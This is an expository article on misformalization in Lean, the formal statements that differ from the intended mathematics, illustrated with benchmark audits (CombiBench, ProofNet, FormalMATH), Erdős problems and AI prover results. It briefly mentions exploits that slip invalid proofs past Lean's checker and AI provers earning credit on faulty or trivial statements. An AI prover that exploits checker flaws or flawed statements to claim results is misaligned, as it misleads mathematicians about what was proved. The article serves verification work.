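The other, who writes and reviews the kind of Lean programs that such exploits use, thinks the exploits are too fragile to survive inspection. If someone prints the invalid definition from the Collatz disproof as ordinary Lean code and compiles it again, Lean reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel. Human reviewers and Claude both quickly recognized that disproof as a cheat. This argument is reasonable for exploits like those already known, but weaker for a flaw spread thinly across a very large proof.

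The bet also covers theorems whose formal statements differ subtly from what people think they mean. A checker can accept these without having a bug. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, submitted a deliberately misstated version of Goldbach's conjecture to Comparator's online service, and all six of the service's kernel checks accepted the proof.

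## Does an accepted formal proof answer the question that was asked?

Karazoupis's misstated version of Goldbach's conjecture passed because a kernel checks a proof only against the formal statement it is given. Nothing in Lean tests whether that statement has the same meaning as the conjecture. A formal statement that differs in meaning from the original problem is called a misformalization, and a correct proof of one can leave the original problem unsolved. SafeVerify and Comparator don't remove this risk, because a person or an AI system had to write the trusted statement they check against.

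### How a translation goes wrong

A formal statement that is missing a hypothesis is stronger than the original, so it is often false. One problem in CombiBench, a collection of 100 combinatorics problems, is to show that the pairs formed from 997 points in the plane have at least 1,991 different midpoints. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that the first Lean version did not require the points to be different. If all 997 coincide, there is only one midpoint, so that version is false.

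Leaving a condition out of the conclusion, by contrast, makes the theorem easier to prove. One algebra exercise in the ProofNet benchmark is to prove that every group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p dividing 312. (A Sylow p-subgroup is a largest possible subgroup whose size is a power of p.) The usual solution takes p = 13. The number of Sylow 13-subgroups must divide 24 and leave remainder 1 when divided by 13, so there is only one, and a unique Sylow subgroup is always normal. The Lean version let p be any natural number. With p = 1, the subgroup containing only the identity qualifies, and it is normal in every group.

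Some omissions are harmless. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also list a linear algebra exercise whose Lean version omits the assumption that the space is finite-dimensional. The theorem holds without that assumption, contrary to their claim, because the axiom of choice, one of Lean's three standard axioms, guarantees that the required subspace exists in infinite dimensions too.

If a theorem's hypotheses contradict each other, any conclusion can be proved from them. Another CombiBench problem concerns an infinite repeating word whose shortest period is N. The Lean version expressed this by requiring that no natural number below N be a period. But 0 is a natural number in Lean, and shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so 0 always counts as a period and no word satisfies the hypothesis. Ammanamanchi and colleagues print a model-generated proof that derives the contradiction in a few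 lines without addressing the combinatorics.

Lean's conventions for arithmetic cause a third kind of problem. A function in Lean must return a value for every input of the right type, even where ordinary mathematics has no answer. For natural numbers, 2 − 3 = 0. Dividing a real number by zero gives 0, so Lean accepts a proof that some real number x satisfies 1/x = 0. Division of natural numbers rounds down, so 1/2 is 0 and n/9 is 0 until n reaches 9. The smallest n for which 1/2 < n/9 is therefore 9 instead of 5.

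In one problem from FormalMATH, a benchmark of 5,560 statements, truncated subtraction reverses the answer. Let M be the set of numbers a² + 1 and N the set of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive integers. M is {2, 5, 10, …}. Since b² − 4b + 5 equals (b − 2)² + 1, N is {1, 2, 5, 10, …}, which contains M. But subtracting natural numbers in Lean gives 0 when the true result is negative, so b² − 4b is 0 for b = 1, 2, 3 and 4. N then becomes {5, 10, 17, …}, which lies inside M.

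These faults can hide in a statement that looks right. Another FormalMATH problem gives a sequence a₁, a₂, … such that, for every positive integer n, the terms a_d for all divisors d of n add up to 2ⁿ. The task is to prove that n divides aₙ. In current Lean notation, the hypothesis and the conclusion are:

- `∀ n, ∑ d ∈ n.divisors, a d = 2 ^ n`
- `∀ n, n ∣ a n`

The symbol ∀ means "for every" and ∣ means "divides". The translation is wrong because it allows n to be 0, which is easy to miss. Lean's library defines the set of divisors of 0 as empty, so at n = 0 the hypothesis becomes 0 = 1, and the conclusion follows immediately. Restricting n to positive integers in both lines repairs the statement. The proof then requires recognizing that aₙ counts the strings of n zeros and ones that are not a shorter string repeated. These strings come in groups of n, because each has n different rotations.

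### What an audit of five benchmarks found

Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that look for faults like these and ran them on five benchmarks: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMATH, CombiBench and ProverBench. Counting forks and corrected editions, there were 13 variants with 10,318 problems in all. The programs produced 4,833 findings, 398 of them with a machine-checked certificate of a defect, such as a counterexample. (One sentence in the paper gives 399, but the rows of its table add up to 398.)

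Dividing either number by 10,318 does not give an error rate, because most findings are only warnings and one statement can trigger several. When a statement contains a division, for example, the program tries to prove that the divisor is not zero. If it fails, it issues a warning, even though the statement may guarantee this in a form the program cannot use. Of 55 warnings that the researchers labelled by hand, 42 were real problems and 13 were false alarms.

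The variants also overlap heavily. Seven of the 13 are editions of miniF2F, and two of those contain the same statements divided into different subsets, so their 74 findings count twice. Half of the certified defects, 199, come from ProverBench files that declare axioms. A prover could simply cite such an axiom, which is a serious fault in a benchmark but is different from mistranslation.

The programs also miss errors of meaning. The exercise about groups of 312 elements contains no subtraction, division or contradiction for them to detect. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested whether language models could find such errors, using 92 problems with known labels. GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning caught 91 percent of the errors, but only 24 percent of its alarms were correct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 87 percent, with 30 percent of its alarms correct. A model can therefore narrow down what a person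 needs to read, but the person still has to decide which alarms are correct.

Faulty statements can raise or lower a prover's score. The researchers picked 20 problems with certified defects that made them unprovable, so both models they tested inevitably scored zero. After they corrected the statements, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved three and Kimina-Prover solved two. Correcting statements that are too weak lowers scores instead, and the provers they tested had lower pass rates on a corrected edition of ProofNet than on the original. Both kinds of fault can occur in one benchmark and partly cancel, so a plausible overall score is not evidence that the statements are sound.

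### Using proof attempts to test the statement

A random sample gives some idea of how often formal statements misrepresent their sources. Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues (2026) describe a public collection of 7,559 Lean statements in *Formal Conjectures*, 1,642 of which are open research problems. They examined 100 statements drawn at random from the collection's first frozen release, excluding the open problems, and found at least 14 unfaithful to their sources. Seven were still valid problems of at least equal difficulty, four were unprovable, and three were weaker than intended. So only about three in a hundred statements could have given a prover undeserved credit.

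The rate for open problems could be higher, because half of the sample consisted of simple test statements, textbook problems and basic facts about definitions. Also, people often find errors by trying to write a known proof in Lean, which they can't do for an open problem.

The maintainers address this partly by letting AI systems try to solve the open problems. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, regularly tries to prove and disprove statements across the collection. When people inspect its successes, they mostly find misformalizations. This makes sense, because a problem that mathematicians have failed to solve for decades is more likely to have been mistranslated into Lean than to have a quick proof.

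By the time of the paper, contributors had fixed 291 misformalizations. In 252 of them, or 87 percent, the source was clear but the translation was wrong. Of these, 140 were misreadings such as wrong quantifiers or dropped hypotheses, and another 103 came from overlooking how Lean treats types and operations. One definition was meant to describe polynomials with only odd coefficients but applied the condition to every power of x. The coefficients above a polynomial's degree are all 0, which is even, so no polynomial qualified. Testing the definition on 1 + x would have exposed the error, and the collection now includes 2,144 small test statements to help catch such mistakes.

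Other errors come from conventions that human readers assume without thinking. One problem on Ben Green's list of open questions is whether, given two fairly large sets of whole numbers between 1 and N, there must be a number in each whose sum is composite. Green meant this for large N. The Lean version included N = 1, where both sets are {1} and the only sum is 2, which is prime.

The original wording of Erdős problem 728 was flawed because it allowed a trivial solution. The problem was to find whole numbers a, b and n, with a and b both larger than εn, such that a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)! and a + b exceeds n by more than C log n. For small ε, setting a = n makes the two products identical, and b can then be as large as necessary. The corrected version also limits how far a + b may exceed n.

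Problems that ask for a value raise a difficulty that also affects numeric-match checks. If a problem asks for the smallest n with some property, a system could define its answer as "the smallest n with that property" and prove it correct. Firsching and colleagues keep the answer in a separate definition so that people can see it, but they say that mathematicians, or AI systems that can reason mathematically, must still judge whether it is meaningful. The separate definition also fixes the type of number in advance. Otherwise, a system asked for the value of 1/2 × 2 could treat the numbers as natural numbers and answer 0.

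### The 44 integer-sequence conjectures

Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* that AlphaProof Nexus settled 44 of OEIS Open's 492 conjectures, working from Lean statements that Gemini had translated automatically. The system first had to prove that each formal definition produced the known opening terms of its sequence. This check catches errors in how a sequence is defined, but it doesn't test whether the conjecture about that sequence was translated correctly.

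According to Adamczewski, a person reviewed all 44 and found no misformalizations. The original paper instead reports that the system proved 44 conjectures that a manual review "found to be correctly formalized and previously unproven". If the reviewers discarded any proofs of faulty statements before arriving at 44, a clean result was guaranteed. The review is good evidence about those 44 conjectures, but it doesn't give an error rate for the other 448.

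Adamczewski used the statements without further checks and thinks some are probably wrong. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 144 conjectures by the stricter count, so at least 100 of them lie outside the reviewed 44. Faulty statements are likely to be over-represented among the settled ones, because they tend to be easier to settle. Disproofs also count, so if a missing hypothesis makes a conjecture false, a model can get credit for finding an easy counterexample. Adamczewski argues that faulty statements are unlikely to favour one model strongly over another. That seems reasonable for ranking models, but the number of real conjectures settled remains uncertain.

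### Correct answers to unintended Erdős problems

Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, many in brief remarks, and Thomas Bloom's website collects them. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes running an AI system called Aletheia on the 700 that the site listed as open in December 2025. An automatic reviewer kept 212 answers as possibly correct. Human graders found 12 of these too ambiguous to mark, 137 wrong and 63 technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 addressed the problem Erdős meant, and eight of those 13 problems already had solutions in the literature.

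These answers were written in ordinary mathematical prose, so the figures don't directly measure how often Lean proofs answer the wrong question. In most of the 50 unintended answers, Aletheia had given a technical term a legitimate meaning other than the website's. A Lean statement fixes the meaning of every term, so whoever writes the statement, rather than the solver, chooses the meanings and can make the same mistake.

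Formalization does not protect against errors in the source. Aletheia found a correct, non-trivial solution to problem 75, which the website had copied accurately from a 1995 paper by Erdős. Outside experts then pointed out that Erdős's wording was flawed, so a perfect Lean translation would have reproduced the flaw.

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns Erdős problem 124, which Boris Alexeev solved in late 2025 with Aristotle, an AI prover from the company Harmonic, using a statement from Formal Conjectures. Ammanamanchi and colleagues call the result a trivial proof of a weaker version than Erdős intended. Firsching and colleagues say that the Lean statement had an unintended extra hypothesis but that the proof did not use it. Both accounts can be true, because a proof that doesn't use a hypothesis also proves the theorem without it, and that theorem may still be weaker than the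 one Erdős intended.

An unintended solution can still lead to a solution of the intended problem. AlphaProof Nexus solved versions of problems 125 and 741(i) in which "density" meant natural density, the limit, as N grows, of the proportion of numbers up to N that belong to a set. For some sets this limit doesn't exist, and a claim about natural density can fail for that reason alone. The wording on the website was changed to "lower density" in one problem and "upper density" in the other, both of which always exist, and the system solved the corrected versions too.

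Tsoukalas and colleagues report that the system solved the real-valued version of a problem from Green's list. Green then explained that the question was about complex-valued functions. Numerical experiments suggested a counterexample to the complex version, and the system proved that the counterexample works.

### Reading a famous result

In 2026 OpenAI announced a proof, with a Lean version, for the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The problem's official description offers four alternative statements to prove. Two say that smooth solutions always exist when no outside force acts on the fluid. The other two say that, for some smooth starting flow and some smooth force, no smooth solution lasts for all time. OpenAI proved the last two, which doesn't settle what happens without a force. A reader therefore has to look at the statement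 first, because "Navier–Stokes solved" could suggest that the proof covers both cases.

The definitions need the same attention. The equations are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f, with ∇·u = 0

where u is the velocity, p the pressure, ν the viscosity and f the force. Suppose the Lean statement had not required f to be smooth. If u and p are smooth, then every other term in the first equation is smooth, so f must be smooth as well. Anyone could then "prove" that smooth solutions sometimes fail to exist by choosing a force with a sudden jump. Leaving out the condition ∇·u = 0 for the starting flow would be just as damaging, since a flow that violates it at the start cannot begin a solution. A contradictory requirement in the definition of "solution" would have the same effect, because then nothing would count as a solution.

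According to Firsching and colleagues, the formal statement OpenAI proved comes from the Formal Conjectures collection, with changes only to imports, labels, the namespace and notation. This is reassuring, because the people who wrote the statement were not trying to make OpenAI's proof succeed. The collection also supplied the formal statements for two other major results of 2026, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution of the Hopf problem about the six-dimensional sphere.

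Many results have no such target. In *Fel's Conjecture on Syzygies of Numerical Semigroups* (2026), the researchers gave AxiomProver a plain-language description of the problem, and it wrote both the Lean statement and the proof. *h1* (2026) reports proofs of eight targets from Formal Conjectures, two of them after corrections to the statements. These results may all be sound, but a reader has to compare each new statement with the original problem and, for the two corrected targets, also judge whether the correction was right.

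*Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) describes four Lean solutions submitted for one conjecture in a 2026 competition. One was a complete proof, one proved only partial results, and the other two had major problems and did not formalize the theorem.

A reader can rely on Lean's kernel to check the proof, however long it is, but still needs to check the statement, every definition it depends on from outside Lean's standard library, and the list of axioms, which should contain only the standard three. The reader also needs to check standard definitions wherever a zero, a subtraction or a division could bring in one of Lean's conventions.
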